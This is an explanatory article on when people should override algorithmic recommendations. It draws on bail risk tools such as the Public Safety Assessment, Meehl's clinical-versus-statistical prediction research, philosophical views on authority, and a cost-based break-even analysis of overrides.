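# When humans should override algorithmic decisions made by machines

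## What does it mean to override a machine?

An override is an authorized person's decision to depart from what a machine recommended or decided. Judges, doctors, child-welfare workers and managers often receive a machine's recommendation before they decide a case, and many are allowed to depart from it. Some overrides correct the machine's mistakes, and others introduce new ones. Much of the evidence on whether overrides improve decisions comes from criminal courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that an outcome there such as a missed court date is far easier to measure than the correctness of a legal opinion.

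*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic city, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge receives a short report with two scores from 1 to 6, which rank defendants by their estimated risk of failing to appear in court and of being arrested again. One defendant scored 5 for failure to appear and 4 for a new arrest, and the algorithm recommended release on condition of reporting in person to a pretrial officer. Suppose that the officer has added a note about a threat of harm to the community, as officers there do in nearly 8% of cases, and that the judge is now inclined to detain the defendant. The law lets the judge decide whether to follow the recommendation or override it.

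Angelova and colleagues formally define an override as any case in which the judge's decision differs from the algorithm's recommendation. The algorithm turns recorded facts about a defendant into a score and recommends release if the score is at or below a threshold, *s*, chosen by its designers. The judge makes a separate prediction and releases the defendant if that prediction is at or below a personal threshold, τ. A judge can therefore override the algorithm without ever opening its report, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of how much thought went into them.

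A judge who detains this one defendant makes a case-level override. The tool stays in use, and the next defendant with the same record gets the same recommendation. A tool-level override is a decision to suspend, correct or replace the machine for all cases. The city has done this several times, updating its tool to fit its current population of defendants. Different people usually hold these two powers. The judge has the defendant's file but cannot rewrite the formula, and the officials who can rewrite it work from totals and averages.

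### Which machines

The machines range from nine-factor checklists to the general-purpose language models of 2026. Courts that predict risk mostly use the simple kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk instruments now in use are old-fashioned statistical scores that add a fixed number of points for each fact about a person. Even COMPAS, the commercial tool at the centre of the public argument about algorithmic fairness, seems to work roughly like a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, a model at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines many decision trees.

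Language models have also reached the courts. In December 2025 a Northwestern University team surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges, and 112 replied. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), more than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose. The true share of users could be lower because most of the sampled judges didn't reply. Lee (2026) reports in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that Quebec's courts now let judges use generative AI to correct or translate their own text but not to determine the outcome of a case.

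Overrides of a language model are harder to identify than overrides of a score. A judge who asks for a summary of the case law gets no explicit recommendation such as "release", so if the judge later departs from the summary, nobody can count that as an override. This is probably one reason almost all the field evidence on overrides in court comes from scores.

### The Public Safety Assessment

Among the most prominent of these scores is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed. Researchers built it from about 750,000 cases, and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that supports courts using the tool, publishes the whole scoring method. The nine inputs, according to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, are:

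- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest
- any prior misdemeanour conviction
- any prior felony conviction
- any prior violent conviction
- failures to appear in court in the past two years
- older failures to appear
- any prior sentence to incarceration

Three predictions each use a different subset of these facts. The score for failure to appear uses the pending charge, prior convictions and the two kinds of missed court date, but not age. The score for a new arrest uses seven factors, including age. Both totals convert to a scale from 1 to 6, with 6 the highest risk. The third prediction, for a new violent arrest, is a flag that is either present or absent. None of the three uses the defendant's job, housing or health.

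The PSA produces scores but does not recommend release or detention, as APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* explains. Officials in each jurisdiction turn the scores into advice with a separate grid, which matches each pair of scores to a level of release, from no conditions up to frequent check-ins or closer monitoring. A defendant would get the same scores everywhere, but the advice can differ between counties because each grid reflects local resources and values.

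People disagree about what to call that advice. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* calls the grid's output "presumptive", meaning a starting point that a judge may depart from once more information comes in, and rejects the word "recommendation". The guide also keeps detention off the grid, because the law requires a judge to settle that question first. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), who ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, call the output a recommendation in *Triage Score*. Whatever the label, the difference between a prediction and a recommendation matters in practice. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions even when the predictions stayed the same.

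When a problem with the grid recurs across cases, the grid itself can be changed. For example, a person with no criminal record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low on the PSA, so the grid may suggest few or no release conditions. A judge can depart from the grid in that case, but if judges keep seeing the same problem, the local policy team can add guidance for such charges to the grid, as many teams have. APPR advises teams to keep the list of exceptions short, since a long one would bring back the inconsistency the grid was meant to prevent.

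### Four possible results

Here, a machine is correct when its recommendation in a given case fits the stated aim of the decision. In bail decisions, the aim is to release people who will return to court and stay out of trouble, and to hold those who will not. When the machine recommends release, there are four possible results.

| | Judge follows and releases | Judge overrides and detains |
|---|---|---|
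| **Machine correct:** the defendant would appear and avoid arrest | No error. The defendant waits for trial at home. | Needless detention. The defendant loses liberty, and the public pays for a jail place that prevents nothing. |
| **Machine incorrect:** the defendant would miss court or commit a new offence | A failure that detention would have prevented. The court loses a hearing, or a new victim suffers harm. | The override prevents the failure. The defendant still loses liberty, but for the reason the law allows. |

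Pretrial detention is associated with a higher likelihood of conviction and longer terms of incarceration, and it can destabilise families, according to the article *Public safety assessment*, which cites work by Sacks and Ackerman. A judge may well hear about a mistaken release but will never find out that a detention was needless, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this gap in the evidence the selective labels problem.

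When the machine recommends detention and the judge is inclined to release, following an incorrect recommendation means needless detention, and overriding a correct one means a missed hearing or a new crime. These consequences are reversed when the machine recommends release and the judge is inclined to detain.

The table simplifies in two ways. First, it records outcomes, while a score gives only the chance of an outcome. In the places where researchers developed the PSA, about 90% of people with the lowest scores succeeded on release. By the table, a judge who detained one of the other 10% would have overridden an incorrect machine, perhaps for no good reason. Judging whether someone overrides well therefore requires looking at many cases. Second, the table assumes that the stricter decision works. Many judges choose between release and cash bail, and Imai and colleagues allow for the possibility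 that cash bail would stop some defendants from offending, have no effect on others, and make others more likely to offend.

### What the person knows and the machine does not

Why would a judge ever do better than a formula built on hundreds of thousands of cases? Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a compact way to think about it. Let X stand for the recorded facts that both the judge and the machine can use, such as age, charges and criminal history. Let U stand for facts that only the judge has. Their examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. Economists call such facts private information. The last term, ε, stands for noise: cues that sway a person but have little or nothing to do with the outcome, such as the judge's own fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. The two predictions are then

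machine's prediction = *f*(X)

judge's prediction = *g*(X, U, ε)

where *f* and *g* are the ways in which the machine and the judge turn information into a forecast. An override helps when it carries U into the decision and harms when it carries ε. The trouble is that the two can feel the same from the bench. Angelova and colleagues count the aggravating factors in a pretrial officer's report as useful private information, and the result of a local football match as the useless sort. Plenty of facts fall between those examples. An out-of-state address sounds like a good reason to expect a missed court date, yet in their data it did not predict misconduct particularly well. Nine in ten judges in the city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

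An override can help or harm even without private information, because *f* and *g* may weigh the same facts differently. A judge may think that being on parole should count for more than it does in the formula. The judge could be right, since the designers of many pretrial tools kept them simple on purpose. But a person who weighs the same record differently from one day to the next loses the formula's main advantage, which is consistency.

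How much information a judge has beyond the score depends on the procedure. In the Utah trial, judges made the first bail decision from a file, with no hearing and no lawyers' arguments. They had the charges, whatever criminal history they chose to look up, and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer. A judge who hears both sides and questions a witness has more information, and so a stronger justification for departing from the score, though a live hearing also introduces more noise. Judges may also fail to use the information they have, since people sometimes follow a machine despite other evidence in front of them, a tendency called automation bias.

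### Three reasons to disagree

So far the judge and the machine have made different predictions about what the defendant will do. Evidence can in principle settle the disagreement if courts release enough such defendants and count how many return to court.

A judge may also accept the machine's prediction but override it to pursue a different aim. This is ordinary and lawful at sentencing, where judges weigh retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending that a score measures. A judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence has not necessarily misjudged the risk. Bail law is narrower. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, and they may not detain a defendant for refusing to admit guilt. The same kind of override can therefore be lawful at sentencing but unlawful at bail, and we can't distinguish the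 two by testing the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

The remaining reason for an override is a different view of how bad each error is. Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 35% chance of reoffending but decide differently because one considers a needless detention worse than a preventable crime. In the formal definition, they make the same prediction but apply different thresholds. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret much of the ideological difference between lenient and severe judges this way, and they regard the choice of threshold as normative. If they are right, the question is who has the authority to choose it, the individual judge or the officials who adopted the tool.

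People seldom record why they override an algorithm, but the direction of their overrides offers a clue. Among Utah cases in which the judge received the PSA, 46.1% ended in cash bail against a recommendation of release without it, and only 5.6% went the other way. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city leaned towards release, overriding 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Disagreement that runs so heavily in one direction looks more like a dispute over thresholds or aims than a series of separate judgements about individuals. It is not proof, however, since a judge who overestimated everyone's risk would produce the same pattern as Utah's.

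### Rules and standards

Legislators have long faced part of this problem, because they must choose between deciding cases in advance and leaving them to whoever handles them. A rule is a legal norm whose requirements lawmakers fix in advance, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves someone to decide what it requires in each case. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by whether their content is settled before or after people act. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards tend to take more work to apply.

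A release grid that judges had to follow would be a rule, because the scores alone would determine the result. If judges could depart from it whenever they thought best, they would be applying something close to a standard, with the score as one consideration among several. The PSA's presumptive grid falls between the two, and the more often judges override it, the closer it comes to a standard.

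## When should a person's judgement replace a formula's answer?

In 1957 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a paper called "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?" Three years earlier, in the book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he had compared two ways of forecasting from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert forms an impression from the facts. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them in the same way every time. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). The 1957 paper concerns a practitioner who accepts this result but thinks the formula is wrong about one patient. Meehl rejected both "always" and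 "never" as answers to the title question.

Using both a formula and clinical judgement doesn't settle what to do when they disagree, though some clinicians replied that the question didn't arise because they used both. Grove and Meehl grant that researchers get ideas from clinical experience as well as from statistics. But a parole board must either release a prisoner or hold him, so if the formula predicts a new crime and the psychiatrist predicts none, it can't act on both forecasts. It could average them. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) mentions a study of business forecasting by Blattberg and Hoch that recommended giving equal weight to the model and the manager, because the managers had information that the models lacked. For a yes-or-no decision, though, the average still falls on one side of the board's threshold, and averaging is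 a third method whose accuracy somebody would also have to check.

### The broken leg and the patient Jones

Meehl's best-known example is about a professor who often goes to the cinema. In the version that *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday Glotz has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table and put the chance near zero. The table leaves out broken legs because they are rare, and nobody could list in advance every rare event that might keep a person at home.

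Meehl gave four features that make this exception safe. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can check. Its correlation with staying at home is close to perfect. There are no interaction effects, so the leg keeps Glotz at home whatever his age, temperament or taste in films. Finally, predicting from the fracture that he will stay at home requires only elementary mechanics, not a doubtful theory.

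Meehl contrasted Glotz with a patient called Jones, whose clinician wants to set the formula aside because of an interpretation of Jones's personality. All four features are missing in this case. A second clinician might interpret Jones differently. The interpretation is only weakly linked to the outcome, and the link may depend on much else about Jones. It also relies on a psychological theory that other psychologists dispute. The clinician may still feel as sure of the interpretation as of Glotz's broken leg.

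Meehl concluded that people should override an established formula when the "situation is as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom". He allowed that some clinicians might have a real gift for spotting exceptions, and proposed that clinicians write down how confident they are in each forecast so that somebody could check whether their high-confidence departures from the formula succeed. He had ended his 1954 book with the same demand, writing that when a clinician claims to be surer this time, we need to know how often the clinician has been right when feeling that way. A good record could therefore justify an override that lacks the four features, which are the best available substitute when there is no record.

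### Experts who saw the formula's answer

"Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment" (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, *Science*, 1989) reviewed several tests that compared people's judgement with a formula's. One used the Goldberg rule, a simple formula that classifies patients as neurotic or psychotic from their scores on a personality questionnaire. The rule was correct 70% of the time, while the average judge using the same scores was correct 62% of the time. Judges who were free to use the rule as they saw fit still did worse than the rule alone.

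A gap of eight points matters a good deal for overrides. Suppose that a judge and the rule disagree about 30 patients in every 100. There are only two possible diagnoses, so in each of those 30 cases either the judge or the rule is right. If the rule is right about 70 patients overall and the judge about 62, the rule must be right in 19 of the disagreements and the judge in 11. Overriding the rule all 30 times would therefore reduce the number of correct diagnoses from 70 to 62. Overriding it only in the 11 cases where the judge is right would raise the number to 81, but the judge would have to be able to tell those cases from the other 19.

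The people in these studies mostly could not improve on the formula's answer. In a study of neuropsychological diagnosis by Leli and Filskov, also in the 1989 review, a formula was correct in 83% of cases. Two groups of clinicians who saw the formula's result before deciding were correct in 68% and 75%, so both would have done better by always accepting it.

Dawes and colleagues describe a similar experiment about baseball. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which of two players had won a league's annual award for most valuable player, and correctly told them that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have scored higher by always following it. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had run such tests in only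 a few settings, and naming past award winners is very different from deciding whether to grant parole.

### Why people see too many exceptions

The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from several such studies, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* (2005), that people allowed to depart from a formula usually find more broken legs than there are. Much of their explanation is about feedback. The selective labels problem affects hiring too, since a professor who interviews job candidates never learns how the rejected ones would have done. Gamblers who recorded their thoughts about football bets spent more time on their losses than on their wins, but they explained the losses away as flukes. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In one experiment, people who put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time. That is a good reason to test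 high-confidence overrides, as Meehl proposed, before trusting them.

Dawes and colleagues also offer a statistical explanation, taken from research on how people combine evidence. An expert's forecasts have three parts: one that a weighted sum of the recorded facts can reproduce, one that is consistent but doesn't fit any such sum, and random variation. Intuition about the whole person would show up in the second part. In study after study, only the first part was related to what happened. If so, an expert who departs from a good formula on intuition is mostly adding the two parts that don't predict anything.

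Random variation alone makes people's judgements much less accurate. Goldberg built a separate formula to imitate each of 29 clinical psychologists, using only the psychologist's own past judgements. Of the 29 formulas, 26 were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Each formula was based on no knowledge that the psychologist lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

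Experts often fail to beat a formula even when they have more information than it uses. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted students' grades from test scores, a long questionnaire and a personal interview, while an equation used only an aptitude score and the student's school record. The counsellors were as accurate as the equation for women and less accurate for men. Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania had met the prisoners and read their files, yet none of their ratings predicted failure on parole. The highest correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.22 for a formula with three variables. Even 0.22 is weak, so someone who knows something more could in principle do better. But Bishop and Trout cite evidence that unstructured interviews make predictions worse than a written file alone, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that a judge gains much from seeing a defendant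 in person.

The case for an exception can look stronger than it is. At the University of Oregon, Robyn Dawes found that a cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants whom the psychology department's admissions committee rejected, and none of those it accepted. Before the department adopted the cut-off, Dawes told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above it, then secretly passed on some below it who seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength. The test was limited because it measured applicants against the committee's opinion and not their later success. Still, it suggests that asking how many people on the other side of the cut-off have the same special quality is a useful check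 before making an exception.

### The studies that favoured clinicians

The largest review of this research, published in 2000 by Grove, Zald, Lebow, Snitz and Nelson, collected 136 studies in which clinicians and formulas had predicted health or behaviour for the same individuals. According to Recht's summary, the formula was clearly better in 46% of the studies, the two were about equal in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in just under 6%. A clear difference was one about as large as the difference between 60% and 50% correct. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and did not have less in any of them.

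Grove and Meehl had hoped that the eight studies in which clinicians beat the formula would reveal a field where human judgement is reliably better, but they found no common subject, profession or other feature. They attribute the eight results partly to luck, which one would expect among 136 studies, and partly to the clinicians' extra information. In a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and others, clinicians did better in 10% of 48 comparisons.

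A person's judgement may be better than a formula's when the person has useful information that the formula lacks. In one medical study that Dawes and colleagues discuss, an intensive-care doctor who had taken the patient's history and done a physical examination predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. In another, doctors who saw their patients made better diagnoses than a formula did. These doctors may have noticed valid signs that were not included in the formula's data. The advantage may not last, however. A newer version of the scoring system, APACHE-III, later beat doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

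Recht argues that the formulas' success follows almost by definition from how researchers keep score. Put everyone with the same recorded data into one group, and let *q* be the share of the group for whom the event happens. A forecaster who sees only that data has to give the whole group the same probability, *p*. If the penalty for each forecast is the squared distance from the outcome, the average penalty is

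*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast is simply the group's past rate, provided that the future resembles the past. For Glotz's Fridays, a constant forecast of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.09. On a Friday when a hunch with nothing behind it lowers the forecast to 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.25.

A person can do better than the formula only by dividing the group by a fact that the formula leaves out and that changes the rate. The broken leg is such a fact, because it separates one Friday with a rate near zero from all the others. The clinician believes that the interpretation of Jones's personality is one too, but we can't know until somebody counts what happened to patients with similar interpretations.

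Recht does not think that a formula should always replace a person's judgement. The argument covers questions with a few possible answers and data that a machine can read, and it assumes that average accuracy is what matters. Doctors and trial judges often weigh benefits that this average leaves out. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes the related point that psychologists' comparisons of the accuracy of risk assessments do not alone show that compulsory guidelines would lead to better treatment decisions than doctors' own judgement. Both objections are sound, but they support judges or doctors who override a formula only if they accept its forecast and have a different aim or a different view of how bad each error is.

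### When to defect from a rule

Bishop and Trout call overriding a prediction rule "defection", and they try to say when it gives better results. They call a rule grounded if we can explain why it succeeds, and ungrounded if we can't. One of their grounded rules uses a patient's age, a blood test, a biopsy and a scan to estimate how far prostate cancer has spread, and doctors understand why three of those four are informative. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which combines 12 facts about an offender, including school problems in childhood and marital status, is ungrounded. It predicts violence well, but no well-confirmed theory explains what most of the 12 contribute.

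An expert can sometimes do better than a grounded rule by overriding it selectively. The expert needs a theory that has itself proved reliable, and the case for overriding is strongest when the theory points to a cue that the rule leaves out. Even then, the expert's advantage tends to be temporary, because somebody can usually build a better rule that includes the cue. Bishop and Trout are deeply suspicious of overriding an ungrounded rule that has worked across many populations. Risk scores for bail seem closer to this kind, since their designers chose the factors for how well they predict.

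Some exceptions are obvious. A psychologist who had built a formula for predicting reoffending admitted to Bishop and Trout that people should correct it if it gives a dead person some chance of committing another crime. In less obvious cases, Bishop and Trout advise people to keep following the formula well past the point that seems reasonable. This is uncomfortable because it requires distrusting the feeling that a case is special, and that feeling will sometimes be right. The evidence from Goldberg's judges and from Leli and Filskov's clinicians still supports the advice, at least for people with no record of successful overrides.

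Bishop and Trout add three qualifications. It makes sense to test a rule against experts in a new field before using it for important decisions there. Its users should keep it up to date, which will often do more good than refining the list of exceptions. And a person who overrides the rule because of a real "broken leg", a decisive fact the rule doesn't take into account, should return to the rule for the next case. Ideally, when the same exception repeatedly proves right in individual cases, it becomes part of the rule.

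### Replacing one's own reasons, or weighing them

Following all this advice means acting against one's own view of a case, and philosophers disagree about whether that can be reasonable. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended one form of it. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is roughly that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Craig explains in *Raz and His Critics* that such an authority's directives give a person a reason to act and exclude some of the person's other reasons from consideration. Raz's claim is called the pre-emption thesis because the directive replaces those reasons rather than being weighed alongside them.

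Raz was writing about action, mainly in law. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief, so that an expert's testimony replaces the evidence one already had. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) notes that this view has been criticised. Its main rival is the total-evidence view, on which people should weigh all their evidence, including the authority's opinion. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies both views to machines and finds the total-evidence view more promising. Its version treats an AI system's output as one contributory reason, which the user combines with independent reasons for or against the same conclusion.

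Jones is the easy case for pre-emption. The formula has a better record than the clinician, so the clinician follows its answer instead of their own interpretation.

The broken leg is a harder case. If the table's 90% replaces everything an observer knows about Glotz's Friday, it replaces the knowledge that his leg is broken, and the observer should expect to see him at the cinema, which nobody would accept. If an answer replaces only the reasons that went into it, the observer can still consider the leg, because the table took no account of fractures. But the clinician can then also consider their interpretation of Jones, because the formula took no account of that either.

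A better reply relies on the exception Raz may allow for clear mistakes, which a person can recognise without going through all the reasoning again. A clear mistake can be small. If every price on a bill is in whole pounds and the total ends in 37 pence, the customer knows the total is wrong without adding anything up, whereas a £200 error may show no such sign. The broken leg is like the 37 pence because it shows that the formula's answer is wrong without a full reassessment. To find a mistake about Jones, however, the clinician would have to assess Jones afresh, a task at which the formula has the better record.

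The total-evidence view has the opposite difficulty. It handles the leg easily, because the leg is very strong evidence and outweighs the table, but its answer about Jones depends on how much weight the clinician gives to the interpretation. The right weight is small, because such interpretations have predicted badly, so a clinician who weighed the evidence well would nearly always agree with the formula. But the people in the studies by Goldberg and by Leli and Filskov did roughly what this view requires. They combined the formula's answer with their own impression, and they gave the impression too much weight.

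A defender of total evidence can answer that a person's poor record at weighing evidence is itself evidence and should count. That seems right, but it brings the view very close to Meehl's advice, and the remaining disagreement is largely about method. Rocchè, in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, reads Raz as offering an indirect theory, which tells people to use a procedure that is not ideal in every case because it gives the best results over time. On this reading, pre-emption can be good policy even if total evidence correctly describes what a perfect reasoner would believe.

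*Second-Order Reasons* (1989) takes a position between the two. It objects that people in institutions commonly rely on reasons about other reasons without excluding those other reasons in the way Raz describes. A presumptive release grid looks like an example, if judges depart from it only when the facts of the case are strong enough. This test would admit the broken leg and usually exclude Jones.

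Total evidence has a clear practical advantage because it keeps people forming their own view of each case. *Epistemic Deference to AI* says that users must keep assessing a system's reliability and never assume it, which is hard for people who have stopped judging cases themselves. Meehl's record-keeping lets clinicians keep making their own judgements while still following the formula. They write down a forecast and their level of confidence, then act on the formula's answer. Over time, this builds a record for comparing the two, and every patient still gets the benefit of the more accurate prediction.

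Some philosophers reject the idea that a machine could be an authority at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that even a very accurate AI system cannot have genuine expertise, and opposes the suggestion that people are obliged to rely on its predictions. The argument has limited bearing on overrides, because a prediction can be worth following even if its source has no expertise. It would be foolish to bet against the table of Glotz's Fridays, for example, without evidence like a broken leg. The argument does bear on who holds authority in a courtroom. If a judge has a duty to follow a release grid, the duty comes from the law and from the officials who adopted the grid, whatever the status of the score. Neither pre-emption nor total evidence settles how strong the case for an override must be, since that also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

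## How do the costs of each error decide whether to override?

How sure does a person need to be that the machine is wrong before overriding it? That depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *c_o* be the cost of overriding a correct machine and *c_f* the cost of following an incorrect one. Take a decision with only two options, such as release or detention, so that if the machine is wrong, the override must be right. If *p* is the chance that the machine is wrong in the case at hand, following it has an expected cost of *p* × *c_f*, and overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c_o*. Overriding is cheaper on average when

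*p* > *c_o* / (*c_o* + *c_f*)

The right-hand side is the break-even point. When both errors cost the same, it is 50%, so the person should override only if the machine is more likely to be wrong than right. When following an incorrect machine costs four times as much as overriding a correct one, the break-even point falls to 20%, so a person can be justified in overriding a machine that is probably correct.

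Nobody can observe *p* in a single case, but a person's past overrides give an estimate. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *s* the share of its errors that the person overrides, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the person overrides. The person then overrides an incorrect machine in a share *se* of all cases and a correct machine in a share *f*(1 − *e*). The chance that an override is right is

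*se* / (*se* + *f*(1 − *e*))

Taken together, the person's overrides are worthwhile when this figure is above the break-even point.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. A human reviewer overrides 6 of the 10 errors, but also 9 of the 90 correct answers. Only 6 of the 15 overrides are right, or 40%, and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. The reviewer is fairly good at telling errors from correct answers, overriding 60% of the errors and only 10% of the correct answers, but the overrides still lower accuracy because there are nine times as many correct answers as errors.

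The table shows what happens when the person becomes more selective, and when the machine's error rate changes.

| Machine's error rate (*e*) | Errors overridden (*s*) | Correct answers overridden (*f*) | Overrides that are right | Accuracy without overrides | Accuracy with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 40% | 90% | 87% |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 57% | 90% | 91.5% |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 19.7% | 98% | 94.3% |
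| 30% | 60% | 10% | 72% | 70% | 81% |

Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that following an incorrect machine costs 4 units and a wrongful override costs 1. In the first row, the machine's 10 errors would cost 40 units per 100 cases if nobody overrode it. With the overrides, the 4 remaining errors cost 16 units and the 9 wrongful overrides cost 9, for a total of 25. The total cost falls even though the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 13, because 9 of the 13 cost only 1 unit each. This agrees with the formula, since 40% of the overrides are correct, which is above the break-even point of 20%.

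A figure such as 40% is an average over all of a person's overrides, and some kinds may be much more accurate than others. Suppose that 3 of the 15 overrides rested on a fact as decisive as Meehl's broken leg, and all 3 were right. Only 3 of the other 12, or 25%, were right. If the two errors are equally harmful, the person should keep making the first kind of override and give up the rest, which would raise accuracy to 93%. Recording the reason for each override as well as the result therefore helps identify which kinds to keep.

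### Better machines need more selective overrides

In the third row of the table, the machine has improved but the person behaves exactly as in the second row. Their overrides, which raised accuracy by 1.5 points in that row, now lower it by 3.7. The machine makes only 2 errors per 100 cases, of which the person corrects 1.2 on average, while the other 98 answers are correct and can be overridden by mistake. To break even on accuracy, the person could override no more than about one in 82 correct answers. Even if following a machine error costs four times as much as a wrongful override, the overrides slightly raise the total cost per 100 cases, from 8 units to 8.1.

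Rearranging the formula shows how selective a person has to be. Overrides are worthwhile when

*s* / *f* > ((1 − *e*) / *e*) × (*c_o* / *c_f*)

The left-hand side measures how well the person distinguishes the machine's errors from its correct answers. With equal costs, this ratio must be above 9 for a machine that errs 10% of the time and above 49 for one that errs 2% of the time. A person usually can't reach such a ratio by trying harder, because demanding stronger reasons for an override tends to lower *s* as well as *f*. The errors that remain after a machine improves may also be harder to spot.

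The opposite happens if the patterns in the machine's data stop holding. In the last row of the table, the machine's error rate has risen to 30%, and the person's ratio of 6 is well above the required 2.3. Overrides that were harmful at an error rate of 10% raise accuracy from 70% to 81%. A limit on overrides that suits a machine in one year can therefore be badly wrong in another.

### Counting the costs once

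The break-even point also depends on which way the machine's recommendation goes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who choose between cash bail and release on a signature. It sets the cost of releasing someone who then misses court or offends at 1, and compares this with the cost of needless cash bail. If needless bail costs a quarter as much, a judge should override a recommendation of release when there is more than a 20% chance that it is wrong, but should override a recommendation of cash bail only when that chance is above 80%. Anyone who argues that judges should override more often because errors are costly therefore needs to specify which errors they mean.

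People deciding whether to override can also easily count the same cost twice. Suppose the designers of a bail tool consider a new crime four times as bad as a needless detention, so the tool recommends detention whenever the risk of a new crime is above 20%. It recommends releasing a defendant with a 15% risk, because release has an expected cost of 0.15 × 4, or 0.6, and detention has an expected cost of 0.85. A judge who agrees with the designers about the costs may still feel that detention is safer because a new crime would be so serious, but the designers already allowed for that when they set the cut-off at 20% instead of 50%. To justify detention, the judge would need a new fact that raised the risk above 20%.

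In Dane County, Wisconsin, where Ben-Michael and colleagues ran their trial, the tool's recommendation already accounts for the county's tolerance for misconduct. A judge there who demands cash bail because the county takes missed court dates seriously is probably counting that attitude twice. The judge may think the county chose the wrong tolerance, but that disagreement is about policy and applies to every defendant with the same scores.

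Applying the formula to bail is difficult because of the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues partly get around this by randomly choosing which cases come with a recommendation. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 60 people who behave well and 15 who don't. With it, the judge releases 58 who behave well and 12 who don't. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the second group must contain about 2 more people who would have behaved well but had to post bail. The recommendation has prevented 3 failures but led to 2 needless demands for bail. It is worth having unless a needless demand for bail is more than one and a half times as bad as a failure.

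The same method can give only a range of possible results for the machine deciding alone, because the machine would release some people for whom the judge demanded bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest keeping the judge's decision as the default and following the machine only in kinds of case where it would do better even at the unfavourable end of the range. Meehl's default was the formula, and a clinician who wanted to depart from it had to justify doing so. When much of the evidence is missing, it may be impossible to show that either the judge or the machine does better, so the choice of default can determine whose decision is followed.

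The time spent on review also counts against overriding. In the second row of the table, overrides produce 1.5 extra correct decisions per 100 cases. If each review takes ten minutes, each extra correct decision takes about 11 hours of work. That might be worthwhile in a murder case but not in a dispute over a parking fine. At the 30% error rate in the last row, each extra correct decision takes an hour and a half.

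### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried a working collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004) explains how TCAS works. The system sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and calculates from their replies how close they will come. It first warns the pilots of traffic and, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

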